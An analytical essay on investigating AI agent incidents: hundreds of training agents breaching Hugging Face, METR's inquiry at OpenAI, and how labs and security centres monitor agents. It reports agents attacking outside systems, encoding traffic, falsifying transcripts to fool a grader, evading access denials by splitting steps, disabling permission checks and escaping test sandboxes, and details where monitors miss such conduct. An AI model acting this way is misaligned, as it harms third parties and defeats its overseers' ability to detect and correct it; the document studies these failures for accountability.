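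The team switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Anyone can download the model and run it on their own machines, where no supplier can refuse a request. GLM-5.2 agents rebuilt the sequence of events, listed the credentials the intruder had touched and separated real damage from decoys. The company estimates that they did this in hours, when it would usually take days. It offers no comparison to support this, and the detailed report took another eleven days, but the estimate is believable given the more than 17,000 recorded actions. Because the model ran in-house, the analysis also sent none of the stolen credentials outside the company.

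Customers usually plan for a supplier's service to go down, but here the service was running and would not do the job. Nobody at Hugging Face had the authority to overrule it. The company advises others to prepare before an incident by choosing and testing a model they can run themselves. That is sound advice for a company with suitable hardware and people who know how to use it. A payroll company would more likely need a contractor with such a model, or a supplier willing to approve the payroll company's security staff in advance.

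Hugging Face adds that it is not arguing against safety measures on hosted models, and the attack is a reason to keep them. Wijk and colleagues think the cyber filters OpenAI left off for the test would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions. The same kind of filter can therefore obstruct both an attack and the investigation of it.

Wijk and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Sol to read the records, and its cyber filters also interfered with their work until OpenAI supplied a version without them, which they call "crucial for our work". Their method therefore depended on permission from the company whose agents they were investigating.

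### What the attack logs could not show

The agents had used another company's rented sandbox as a base for the attack. In *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, skybrian quotes Hugging Face's explanation that it recovered some of the agents' logs from this sandbox and matched them with logs from its own platform. The matching matters because the agents fully controlled the sandbox, and whoever controls a machine can usually edit its logs.

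Even with good logs, a simple first scan found only a quarter of the secrets the agents had collected, because they had encoded much of their traffic. A list of credentials to revoke based on that scan would have omitted the other three quarters, with no sign that any were missing. Hugging Face found the rest by working out the encoding. It had also begun replacing credentials more widely as a precaution, which is sensible while an inventory is uncertain.

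Hugging Face also could not tell from the logs who was behind the attack. On 16 July, it could describe the intruder's movements in detail but did not know which model was involved or whose it was. People connected the attack to OpenAI by talking to each other. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) recounts that OpenAI asked Hugging Face on 20 July to revoke the credentials it had found, and learned that Hugging Face had already done so.

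From outside, the attacker looked like one persistent agent. Hugging Face describes it as starting afresh in each short-lived environment, rebuilding its tools and carrying on. Wijk and colleagues, who could read the agents' reasoning, counted about 700 agents that took part and gave one another assignments. A single agent going too far would point to different failures at OpenAI than hundreds of agents recruiting each other, so a forum with only the victim's logs might have asked the wrong questions.

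Hugging Face's findings are also narrower than they may sound. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, warns that finding no unauthorised package doesn't mean the agents could not have changed one. The agents did gain write access to Hugging Face's code, although the company's review found no unauthorised changes. On 29 July, Hugging Face amended its report to make clear that the agents had not compromised Modal itself. They had operated from a sandbox that a Modal customer had left unsecured. The amendment moved the fault from Modal to its customer, but readers had the earlier version for two days.

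No outside forensic firm had confirmed the report when it came out, and Forlini notes that OpenAI contributed to it. The report is more credible, though, because Hugging Face admits to serious mistakes that a company trying only to look like a blameless victim would have left out. For example, a configuration error gave a single credential administrator rights over several internal clusters of servers.

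### Six days at OpenAI

METR reached an agreement with OpenAI on 29 July, and the three researchers started that evening. They had planned to stay for two days, but OpenAI invited them back twice in August, for a total of six days. By the end they had about 1,300 transcripts, each a record of one agent's actions and reasoning, and a copy of the main message board with more than 70,000 messages and files. They also questioned nine OpenAI researchers in some depth.

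Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens (words or pieces of words), far too much for three people to read. The team gave the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol agents, which often managed other agents and produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. The researchers found it difficult to check this work by hand because they could seldom understand a message or a piece of reasoning without a lot of context, and the agents' reports often failed to highlight the most important findings. They say they had to defer to the agents "to a substantial extent".

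Some of the agents' errors went unnoticed for a while. One agent left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two datasets. The analysis agents also tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent they were reading about, which is harder to correct for. In one case, an attacking agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code, with a harmless-sounding description. The analysis agent that wrote up the episode did not spell out that this was malicious and deceptive. A second analysis agent reviewed the write-up and suggested that it may have made the episode sound too worrying, because the attacker had approval from the other agents on the message board.

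About 5% of the attacking agents were GPT-5.6 Sol, so the model was partly investigating copies of itself. Wijk and colleagues did not catch it lying about what it read, but they are not confident that they would have. An open-weight model running on OpenAI's machines, like the one Hugging Face used, might have removed this conflict of interest, though it would probably have been less capable. Still, the researchers are surely right that they could not have done a similar investigation in six days without AI.

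OpenAI first provided about 285 transcripts, which its staff had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the researchers pointed out the gaps, OpenAI supplied 1,196 in mid-August, chosen by a broader search and partly overlapping with the first set. Until then, the researchers had thought "PHASEONE", a word that appeared throughout the message board, was a stage in a large project. With the larger set, they learned that it was the name of an agent that directed much of the group's work. An early version of the report would therefore have been wrong about who was giving the orders.

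To check how complete the new set was, the team drew 100 random messages from the board and looked for the action that produced each one. They concluded that the agents in their dataset accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity, and that the transcripts preserved a little over 90% of it.

### Falsified transcripts

At least 96 of the transcripts, about 7%, contained falsified records, each showing at least one action or result that differed from what really happened. The agents were trying to deceive the automated grader, and Wijk and colleagues saw no agent that gave deceiving a human as its reason. The agents did not alter their written reasoning, which helped expose them. In one transcript, a trivial test command returns a word it could not have produced, and the agent then remarks that the trick has worked.

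The researchers kept these transcripts in the dataset. They had analysis agents search every transcript for falsification and reported the count. They also looked for subtler or more extensive cases but found none. All the successful falsifications that they knew of were small experiments and easy to spot. The search still missed several of them, including one by the agent that founded the message board, so the true share is probably higher than 7%.

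Wijk and colleagues considered whether a better forgery could have escaped them. They argue that there is a large gap between crude tests and tampering that erases its own traces, and that they would have expected to see some attempts in between. This is a reasonable argument, but it relies on a search by the same fallible analysis agents. OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, after agents had held administrator rights over the system that stored it. The researchers think it unlikely that agents altered the board much, but say they cannot rule it out.

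OpenAI found that tampering never altered the logs its monitors read, which seems to conflict with METR's transcripts, since those plainly contained altered results. The two can both be true if the monitors read a separate record, or if OpenAI meant only changes made to a log after it was written. The difference matters to anyone who relies on those monitors, and OpenAI could settle it by specifying which record they read.

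### When a reconstruction can serve as an account

An auditor trusts a bank statement more than the client's ledger because the client did not write the statement. Investigators of AI agents likewise need original logs from a system that the agents under investigation cannot reach. Hugging Face had two sets of logs to compare, although the agents had got into both environments. OpenAI's systems, rather than the agents, recorded METR's transcripts, but the agents got false results into the transcripts. Tamper-evident logging, which makes later edits detectable, would help with the message board but not with results that were already false when recorded.

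A reader also has to be able to trace a finding back to the log entries behind it. Hugging Face quotes commands and gives times to the minute, so a court with access to the logs could look up a disputed step without redoing the analysis. METR's transcripts had no times for individual actions, so the team estimated them and tested the method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved. The team also traced many messages to the agents that wrote and read them. But some anecdotes in its report come from analysis agents' summaries that nobody checked closely against the transcript, so a forum should treat those anecdotes as leads to check.

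Checking a random sample of the machine's findings by hand gives some protection. Suppose a person checks 100 findings and all are correct. If 3% of the machine's findings were wrong, a sample with no errors would occur only about one time in twenty (0.97 to the power of 100 is roughly 0.05), so the checker can be fairly confident that the error rate is below 3%. Across the 17,600 actions that Hugging Face recovered, an error rate just under 3% would still mean about 500 mistakes.

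Random samples are also likely to miss the few events that matter most. At 22:43 on 11 July, the agents used the credential with administrator rights over several clusters. A random sample of 100 actions has about a 1 in 176 chance of including that action. People should therefore check every entry that a conclusion about blame depends on, and sample the rest.

To learn how much an AI agent misses, investigators need to test it on cases they know about from another source, because checking its findings can't reveal what it overlooked. Hugging Face learned that its first scan had found a quarter of the secrets only because it had a better method to compare it with. Wijk and colleagues learned that their search for falsified records was incomplete because they had come across cases it missed. They list several of their agents' mistakes, but rates of false and missed findings would better help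 readers judge how far to trust the other findings.

Finally, a person has to sign the report, because an analysis agent has nothing at stake when it answers to a forum. Four people signed Hugging Face's report and three signed METR's. But someone who signs a thousand pages without time to check them becomes a moral crumple zone. Wijk and colleagues avoid this fairly well by stating openly what they could not verify.

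### Who set the terms

OpenAI set the period under investigation, 26 June to 13 July. This left out the message boards that agents had used in training since May and most of their attack on OpenAI's own infrastructure. The two sides agreed on seven questions, nearly all about the agents: which models took part, what they did, how they reasoned, and whether they colluded or hid anything. OpenAI asked for the seventh, whether the ExploitGym test had contributed to the misbehaviour. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that on-call staff decided on 27 June to let the run continue. None of the seven questions covered that decision, although it fell within the period under investigation.

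OpenAI could also remove non-public information. The team's private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' raw reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public report, so the researchers paraphrased others and marked the paraphrases. They state at the start that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions. They relied on OpenAI's word for some other facts. For example, they saw only one transcript from before 6 July, and OpenAI attested that it was missing no critical steps from the ten days before that date.

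These terms were too narrow to hold OpenAI's management to account. The public learned a great deal from the inquiry about what the agents did, but almost nothing about the people who could have stopped them. The narrow terms do not mean that the findings are biased, however. One unflattering finding for OpenAI is that hundreds of agents joined the attack although they recognised that it was out of bounds. OpenAI also provided more data and more time when the researchers asked for them, which it would have had little reason to do if it wanted a whitewash.

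METR took no payment, though it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. Its need for access is a less visible pressure but may matter more. METR can investigate only companies that let it in, and the researchers knew that their report might discourage other developers from inviting outsiders. They write that this affected some of their judgement calls in drafting and redaction, but that they stand by their conclusions. They deserve credit for disclosing this, but a forum in Bovens's sense should not need the goodwill of the organisation it is judging.

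The day before it reached the agreement with OpenAI, METR published a more ambitious proposal. It wants AI companies to log such incidents systematically and have independent researchers lead, or at least thoroughly review, investigations of the worst ones. METR had already documented 44 incidents at major developers in which agents acted against their users' intentions. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, investigators would look for root causes, including which training runs had reinforced the behaviour and whether the planned fixes would address it. They would need to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data, which could take months. At OpenAI, METR got interviews and most of the transcripts, but the company had deactivated the main model, and the behaviour's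 origins in training were out of scope.

Air-accident investigators have had stronger powers for decades. Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the main treaty on civil aviation, requires the investigating authority to be independent and gives it unrestricted authority over how it conducts the inquiry. The investigator in charge has control of the wreckage and flight recorders and unhampered access to them. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board can also issue subpoenas. The manufacturer and the airline normally take part because the investigators need their engineers, but the Board decides what to examine and writes the conclusions. It can examine maintenance, training and management as well as what the pilots did in the last minutes of the flight.

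Air-accident investigators also keep some evidence confidential. American law forbids the Board to release cockpit voice recordings, so it publishes written transcripts of the relevant parts instead. At OpenAI, by contrast, the company under investigation had the final say over what non-public information to withhold. Air-accident investigators don't punish anyone, because their stated purpose is to prevent accidents. American law keeps the Board's reports out of lawsuits for damages, partly so that people will speak frankly. Regulators and courts deal with the consequences separately.

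An investigator with comparable powers in July could have secured the message board and the transcripts, chosen the dates, and asked the June responders why they let the run continue. The investigator would still have had more than a thousand transcripts to review, many millions of tokens long, and would probably have used AI agents to read them.

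## AI monitors of a laboratory's own agents

AI laboratories also use AI models to monitor their own agents during everyday work. OpenAI had been routinely monitoring its employees' coding agents for about nine months by the time of the Hugging Face breach. It described the system in March 2026, and *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) reported the system's main figures.

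Coding agents inside a laboratory are awkward to supervise because they can use some company systems and read the documentation and code of the safeguards meant to restrain them. In some cases, they could try to change those safeguards.

### One session at OpenAI

OpenAI described a case in which a coding agent got an "Access is denied" error. The agent tried several ways around the restriction, hid what looked suspicious and split the job into small steps, none of which was alarming by itself. It eventually switched to an allowed method.

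The monitor did not interrupt any of this, because it reads a session only after the session has ended. It runs on GPT-5.4 Thinking and receives the full record, including the user and developer messages, the agent's replies and chain of thought, and each tool call and its result. The full record helped in this case, because a reader who saw one step at a time would have had little reason to object.

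The monitor looks for behaviour that conflicts with what the user wanted or with OpenAI's security and compliance rules. Within 30 minutes of a session's end, it assigns any suspicious case a category and a severity level and alerts staff. Two teams, Safety Oversight and Security Incident Response and Investigation, review the moderate-severity cases. People see only the flagged sessions, which OpenAI says limits how much of its employees' work others read.

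After this case, OpenAI rewrote the developer prompt, the standing instructions its staff had given the agent, because the wording had encouraged the evasion. Similar incidents then became rarer but did not stop, so the staff who wrote the prompt had caused part of the problem.

The 30 minutes, counted from the end of the session, can understate the delay. If an agent does damage ten minutes into a six-hour session, the alert may arrive six hours and twenty minutes later, and a person still has to read it. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, by researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), recommends that companies report the time between an attack and its detection, which would include the rest of the session.

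### Seven alerts a day

Over five months, the system read tens of millions of sessions. About 1,000 of them led to moderate-severity alerts, which is six or seven a day for the reviewers. Many of these alerts came from colleagues deliberately provoking the agents. No real session reached the highest level. If each alert took an hour to review, they would keep about one person busy.

If "tens of millions" means 30 million, the agents ran roughly 200,000 sessions a day, and about one in 30,000 led to a moderate alert. The two teams would have had no such alert to prompt them to open any of the other sessions. The employee who started a session may have followed it, but people use agents largely to avoid doing that.

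Staff have few alerts to review partly because of where OpenAI set the threshold. If the monitor flagged one session in 1,000, they would have 200 a day to read, and the queue would begin to resemble the payroll analyst's 400 closed alerts. Whoever sets the threshold therefore decides how much misconduct staff hear about.

The absence of highest-level alerts is reassuring about a fairly narrow danger. OpenAI reserves that level for rare and serious misalignment such as coherent scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own plan. The company had found no motives in its agents beyond finishing the task. But the agents that attacked Hugging Face were mostly trying to get a better score. If severity depends more on motive than on damage, the monitor might rate a similar attack as moderate.

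Less than 0.1% of traffic went unmonitored, mainly in bespoke or local setups. In 30 million sessions, that could still be almost 30,000. These sessions are also unrepresentative, because an employee who builds an unusual setup may well have given the agent unusual permissions too.

### What both the monitor and the employees missed

OpenAI said that the monitor had flagged every interaction that employees reported through other channels, as well as incidents that might otherwise have gone unnoticed. This does not establish that the monitor misses very little.

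Suppose agents misbehave in 1,000 sessions. In 100 of them the misconduct is obvious, and both the employees and the monitor catch every case. In the other 900 it is subtle, and the employees notice none of it, while the monitor flags 90 cases. The monitor has caught every case the employees caught and 90 more, but it has found only 190 of the 1,000.

Ecologists estimate fish populations in a similar way. They catch some fish, mark and release them, and then check what share of the next catch is marked. The estimate is sound only if marked fish are as easy to catch as the rest. Misconduct that an employee has noticed is probably much easier for a monitor to catch than misconduct nobody has noticed, so GovAI finds OpenAI's comparison uninformative. If employees made only a few reports, the comparison would be even less informative.

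OpenAI acknowledges that it cannot yet measure with confidence how much the monitor misses in real use. It also tested the monitor on agents trying to sabotage code changes. The monitor caught every attempt, but OpenAI says the test was easier than real work in several respects. Planting known misconduct in the traffic is still the most direct way to measure misses, though the accuracy of the result depends on how closely the planted cases resemble what a misbehaving agent would really do.

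### Anthropic: fifty transcripts a week

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026) describes two AI monitors that check part of the company's internal traffic. The first reads an agent's output and reasoning, and the second also reads the prompt that led to them. The first covers all outputs with extended reasoning from the most common agent software, for most employees. The second covers a quarter of the exchanges in which such an agent takes an action, 0.2% of other internal traffic that shows signs of tool use, and everything the first monitor flags.

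Sampling a quarter of actions lets the second monitor see more than a quarter of the activity, because a session usually contains many actions and each later prompt generally includes what came before. If the sampling is independent, the monitor has a 94% chance of seeing at least one action in a ten-action session (1 − 0.75¹⁰). At a sampling rate of 0.2%, it has only an 18% chance even in a session with 100 actions.

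Each monitor flags about 1% of what it reads, which is far more than people can check. At 200,000 items a day, that would be 2,000 flags. Other software then discards common false alarms (about 95% of the second monitor's flags) and summarises the rest so that the worst cases appear first. Researchers who specialise in controlling untrustworthy models then read about 50 transcripts a week.

Anthropic's fifty a week is about seven a day, almost exactly OpenAI's rate. The companies have different models and monitors, so the match may be a coincidence. Anthropic's number seems to depend on how much the researchers can read as well as on how much misconduct there is, so a doubling of misconduct might not show up in it.

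The second stage can discard incidents that matter. Anthropic's model Mythos Preview twice deleted large numbers of jobs on a computing cluster by mistake. The monitor flagged both incidents, but the second stage did not pass them on, probably because Anthropic had tuned it to look for the beginnings of a catastrophe. The company says it would have wanted to see them. In a small test of this stage, staff planted five transcripts from an internal exercise in a day's traffic, and it passed on four. With so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 28% to 99%.

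When reviewers find something strange, they post it on Anthropic's internal Slack, and staff decide how much effort to put into investigating it. Anthropic has not evaluated how well these investigations work.

Another deletion came to light only because of the damage it caused. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary on the company's second Risk Report, describes the episode. An employee whose sessions Anthropic neither logged nor monitored gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Because of old instructions, the agent started sub-agents with their permission checks turned off, and one of them deleted many jobs. Anthropic believes the sub-agent was trying to delete only its own jobs, but has no record to confirm this.

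Evaluations were a larger gap. In July, Anthropic found three incidents, the earliest from April, in which its models had gained access to real computer systems during tests in an outside company's environment. It looked only after OpenAI had disclosed its own breach. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, lists the changes since then. After-the-fact monitoring now covers most other internal use of agents built on its strongest models. In internal evaluations, a classifier (a model that labels actions as allowed or forbidden) checks for attempts to break out. If it detects one, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person, so any human decision comes after the run has stopped.

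### Google DeepMind and Meta

*Securing the future of AI agents* (Shah and Flynn, June 2026) describes an internal Google DeepMind prototype that had reviewed a million coding tasks after the fact and passed suspicious ones to people. Most of the flagged events came from agents that had misread an instruction or been too eager, which agrees with what OpenAI found. Google DeepMind used the work to build a live monitor for its Gemini Spark agent. The monitor helps staff respond to problems such as accidental data deletion.

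Shah and Flynn name three measures of a monitoring system: coverage, recall (the share of misbehaviour that it catches) and time to response. These are the right measures, but their post gives no values for them. Flynn told Fortune (2026) that a monitor should recognise normal behaviour for each task and quickly cut off an agent's access if the agent departs from it. Google DeepMind's *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* (2026) reports that by July the researchers had worked with Google's security teams to build monitoring into agents used internally.

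| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Over 99.9% of internal coding traffic | From all to 0.02%, depending on the traffic (April); since widened | A million coding tasks reviewed |
| Delay | Up to 30 minutes after the session ends | After the fact; immediate in internal evaluations since August | After the fact; live for Gemini Spark |
| Who reads alerts | Safety oversight and security response teams | AI control researchers | Human reviewers |
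| What can halt work | On-call staff and automatic pauses, for research models since the July breach | The classifier, in internal evaluations | Supervisor models that block harmful actions, under the published plan |

The companies say far more publicly about how they detect problems than about who may act on an ordinary alert, for example by stopping an employee's agent.

Meta has revealed the least. GovAI knew of only two companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, that had published anything on after-the-fact monitoring, and Google DeepMind's post makes a third. On 5 August, Meta disclosed that its Muse Spark 1.1 model had reached the internet during a cybersecurity evaluation and broken into an outside organisation's system. Meta told Fortune (2026) that it was investigating and would publish a full retrospective. Two days after the disclosure, US senator Lisa Blunt Rochester (2026) wrote to Mark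 Zuckerberg to ask whether Meta could detect anomalies in real time and how it had authorised weaker safeguards for the test. The letter does not by itself oblige Meta to answer.

### METR's look inside four companies

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026, assessed whether agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents that run without any human's knowledge or permission. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model, including the raw chain of thought, and shared non-public information about how it used and monitored its agents.

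METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment, but that they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept it going against a serious effort to shut it down.

Much therefore depends on whether anyone opens an investigation. At OpenAI and Anthropic, reviewers read only the few sessions that the monitors flagged. According to METR, the companies' monitors caught many instances of harmful behaviour but varied in quality, and outside testing found gaps.

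METR had more freedom in this pilot than in its later inquiry at OpenAI, because no company had the right to approve the published report. But each company could remove or anonymise non-public facts about itself, and until it approved the release of its information, it could withdraw without the public knowing. METR also left out some unflattering claims that it could not solidly defend and that had little bearing on its conclusions, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. It writes that the pilot "was not designed to provide robust accountability".

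### When a second monitor helps

Adding a second monitor helps less when it tends to miss the same cases as the first. Suppose that each of two monitors misses 5% of cases. If their errors are independent, both miss 0.25% (0.05 × 0.05), or 25 cases in 10,000. But if the second misses 60% of the cases that the first misses, both miss 3% (0.05 × 0.6), or 300 in 10,000. Testing the monitors separately would not reveal this difference, because each misses 5% of cases either way.

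The arithmetic also assumes that one alarm is enough to get a person's attention, but in Anthropic's two-stage system a case has to pass both stages before anyone sees it. If the first stage flags 90% of bad cases, the second passes on 80% of those, and the reviewer recognises 90% of what arrives, people act on about 65% of bad cases. Extra stages of this kind save reviewers' time but miss more bad cases. GovAI therefore asks companies to report what share of planted attacks reaches human review and what share of those the reviewers escalate.

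AI monitors are likely to miss the same cases. Laboratories usually monitor their models with other models of their own, which share much of their training. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the mistakes of more than 350 models on two public leaderboards and a job-application screening task. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. On a question with four options, random wrong choices would match only a third of the time. Errors were more similar between models from the same company, and between larger and more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

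The study's 60% measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both fail, so it differs from the 60% in the calculation above. A laboratory needs to know how often the second monitor fails when the first has failed, which it could measure by running both on the same planted cases. Still, the study gives reason to doubt that buying a monitor from a competitor would make the two monitors' errors independent.

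In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), Goel and colleagues found that models grading other models' answers favoured models whose mistakes resembled the graders' own, even after the researchers controlled for each model's accuracy.

Models can also be lenient towards their own work. Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, tested models on four sets of coding and tool-use tasks. The models more often failed to report a risky or incorrect action when it appeared earlier in the conversation as their own than when a user presented the same action in a fresh conversation. Merely telling a model in a fresh conversation that the action was its own did not have this effect. OpenAI's arrangement, in which a separate run reads a finished session, should therefore avoid most of the problem, but the problem remains when an agent reviews its own change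 before submitting it.

A monitor's accuracy also depends on how strong it is compared with the agent. METR (2026) found this by giving agents a hidden second task alongside their main one and having monitors of varying strength look for it. Choosing a monitor is difficult because a laboratory's newest model is likely to understand the agent best but to share most of its blind spots, while an older model may share fewer of them but miss more overall. OpenAI staff say they mainly use the strongest models and also run others, including older ones, over each session, which seems a sensible compromise.

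A monitor might also deliberately cover for the agent. Anthropic looked for this in April. Its researchers spent tens of hours reading transcripts, many of them picked at random or found by keyword search, and found few important misses and no sign that models had tampered with scores. They also staged situations in which a model might be tempted to overlook misconduct by another copy of itself, and no model did anything concerning. Anthropic describes these staged tests as small and probably unrealistic, and another Claude model did most of the grading. Monitors can also fail together without colluding. In METR's inquiry at OpenAI, the analysis agents drifted towards the point of view of the agents they were reading about, with no apparent plan to do so.

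Anthropic also argues that a monitor need not catch every attempt. Suppose a model has n good opportunities to attack and takes each with the same probability. Whatever that probability is, the chance of exactly one attack is at most (1 − 1/n)ⁿ⁻¹, which is 44% for three opportunities and falls towards 37% as n grows. The model is therefore more likely to attack either never or at least twice than exactly once, and repeated attempts give the monitor more chances to catch it.

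A monitor that misses 20% of attempts would miss three in a row only 0.8% of the time if the misses were independent. But if the model uses the same trick each time and the monitor can't detect it, three attempts are no easier to catch than one. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi (2026) doubts a similar argument in the August report because monitors already find a good deal of milder misconduct that the company tolerates, so a serious case might not stand out.

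### Who owns the threshold, and who tells the board

Banks and other large companies have long had to decide who checks the people who run the controls. Many use the Three Lines Model of the Institute of Internal Auditors, a professional body. The first line is the teams that do the work and are responsible for its risks. The second line is risk and compliance specialists who support, monitor and challenge those teams. The third line is internal audit, which examines the other two and reports to the board, independently of management.

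In *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2023), the governance researcher Jonas Schuett proposes that AI developers adopt three lines of defense, with research and product teams in the first, risk and compliance teams in the second and internal audit in the third. In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023), he argues that auditors could discover safety practices that do not work, give the board a more accurate picture of the risk and take reports from whistleblowers. He accepts that audit slows work down, that senior managers can gain control of it and that it depends on the auditors' ability to spot bad practices. The last point is serious for AI monitoring because few people could tell whether a monitor's test cases are realistic.

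In a laboratory, the engineers and researchers who run agents are the first line. They have to deal with false alarms, so they should not set the alert threshold. The second line should set it, which at OpenAI would include Safety Oversight, and should record each change, the reason for it and its effect on misses. Anthropic said in April that it regularly updated the filters in its second stage without evaluating the effect on how much they caught. Each change may have been sensible, but nobody could have told the board whether the system was getting better or worse.

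The team that runs a monitor should not be the only one to test it, and the people who read its alerts need testing too. At Anthropic, automated monitors flagged faulty training environments, but human reviewers dismissed some of the flags as false positives, so those environments stayed in use longer than they should have. The company is tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag. An auditor could also recheck a sample of the dismissed flags, which the reviewers have little reason to do.

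Other failures take much less expertise to find. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, Anthropic's filters against biological misuse were off from May 2025 to April 2026 for all traffic from its human-feedback vendors, about 133 million exchanges by some 50,000 people. The setting that turned off the filters also turned off the record of what they would have flagged, so there were no flags to review. Anthropic later searched the transcripts it had kept and found no evidence of concerning misuse. An auditor with a list of the company's controls would probably have found the gap by the end of summer 2025 by sending a harmless test case through each control every quarter.

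The board comes last in the chain and can question management only about what it hears. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) covers external review of the company's risk reports, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects a majority of the board, may request one. According to thezvi, the Trust had not requested a review of the August report. METR's visits cannot replace a third line of internal audit, because METR comes by invitation and writes for the public. An internal auditor could give directors unredacted versions of the figures that GovAI wants companies to publish, including the share of planted attacks that reached a person and how long detection took.

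## AI triage in security operations centres

A security operations centre (SOC) is the team that watches an organisation's systems for attacks and handles alerts. A large SOC can receive thousands of alerts a day, whereas AI laboratories tune their monitors so that reviewers get a few. Companies now let AI agents close many SOC alerts before a person has seen them.

Analysts usually work in tiers. Tier 1 does triage, closing or escalating each alert. Tier 2 investigates the escalated cases, and tier 3 takes the hardest ones and hunts for intruders that no rule has detected. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) explains that most alerts are harmless, partly because organisations write their detection rules broadly. Wrongly escalating an alert wastes some of an analyst's time, but wrongly closing one can let an attack continue, as happened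 at the payroll company.

AI agents do not always replace careful human work, because people would have ignored some of the alerts that agents triage. *A Unified Framework for Human-AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers* (Mohsin, Janicke and colleagues, 2025) cites a global study in which SOC teams received 4,484 alerts a day and ignored 67% of them.

### One phishing alert

Suppose the payroll company uses Microsoft's Security Alert Triage Agent, and an employee reports an email with a link to a fake login page. According to Microsoft, the agent starts as soon as the report creates an alert. It assigns the alert to itself and tags the incident so that analysts can see what it is working on. It then examines the email using information about the company, which can include lessons from analysts, for example that genuine messages about staff benefits come from only one address.

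If the agent decides the email is harmless, it marks the alert as a false positive and resolves it without asking anyone. If it decides the email is malicious, it leaves the incident open for an analyst, who has to find out whether anyone entered a password, remove copies from other mailboxes and perhaps isolate a laptop.

This arrangement prevents the agent from locking an employee out by mistake, but it also lets the agent end an inquiry on its own. If an employee typed in a password before reporting the email and the agent wrongly closes the report, the security team loses its best chance to reset the password before the intruder logs in.

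### What three products may do alone

Microsoft's customers choose which types of alert the agent handles. Phishing triage is generally available, while triage of cloud and identity alerts is in preview. The agent needs permission to read security data and manage alerts, and for phishing it also reads the content of emails. Microsoft recommends giving the agent its own identity. Customers can instead connect an existing user account, but Microsoft advises using a dedicated one with a distinct name. If the agent used an employee's account, an investigator might later find that employee's name on alerts the agent had closed.

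The agent records its reasoning as a decision tree, and its actions go into an audit log. The feedback page shows who gave each piece of feedback and when. If the customer removes the agent, the history of triaged incidents stays but the feedback disappears. A company that hurriedly removed a faulty agent could therefore delete the feedback that caused its errors. Pausing the agent is safer, but only a security administrator can do this, so a tier-1 analyst who notices a series of wrongly closed incidents at night has to contact one.

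Google's Triage Agent searches the logs, checks files and addresses against threat intelligence, and returns a verdict with a confidence level. Google Cloud's *Triage alerts with the Triage Agent* gives 60 seconds as the average investigation time. The agent stops early if its initial check suggests low risk, so the alerts it is most likely to call harmless may get the least investigation. It also doesn't automatically analyse alerts beyond a set limit. An attack that sets off hundreds of alerts could exceed this limit, so a SOC needs to decide beforehand who will investigate the rest.

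Google's SOC agent had investigated more than 5 million alerts by June 2026, according to TechInformed's *Google's SOC agent cuts alert review from 30 minutes to 60 seconds*. It supports closing alerts as well as repairs. Analysts can see the steps of each investigation, but customers have to switch on audit logging for the agent themselves. In *Agentic defense with Google Security Operations*, Google Cloud promises that analysts keep control of "critical, high-impact actions". Most people would take that to cover shutting down a server, but it is less clear that it covers closing an alert.

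CrowdStrike's Charlotte AI judges alerts from laptops and servers and recommends what to do. Customers can connect it to automated workflows that isolate a machine, and can choose to let those workflows run without an analyst's approval. CrowdStrike (2025) calls this "customer-defined bounded autonomy". Because customers set the agent's limits, they also bear much of the responsibility for explaining those limits when something goes wrong.

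### How accurate the agents are

CrowdStrike reported that Charlotte AI agreed with the company's own expert analysts more than 98% of the time. A later CrowdStrike datasheet called this "+98% accuracy". Agreement is a weak measure when real attacks are rare. If 20 of 10,000 alerts are real attacks, an agent that closes every alert as a false alarm agrees with a perfect analyst 99.8% of the time. CrowdStrike's alerts probably include a larger share of real attacks than that, but readers cannot tell from the figure how many of the disagreements were attacks that the agent dismissed.

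The same problem affects small academic tests. In *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026), GPT-5 scored 97.1% on a set of 35 alerts, but its one mistake was missing one of the five real attacks. On a larger, balanced set, it caught 96% of the attacks.

Tsegai and colleagues built a harder test. They replayed four days of recorded company activity, including an attack, and gave each agent one alert and search tools. The agent had to decide what to look up. Of the 1,247 alerts, 225 belonged to the attack. The researchers tried five common ways of organising an agent, all running on GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025. The best missed 40.4% of the attack alerts and the worst about 70%.

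The agents missed many attacks after searches that found nothing. They tended to treat an empty result as a sign that nothing was wrong, though it may only mean that they had searched for the wrong thing. Across the five designs, agents closed 1,148 alerts after finding no records, and 211 of those (18%) were attacks. Attacks made up the same share of all the alerts, so closing an alert after an empty search was no safer than closing one at random.

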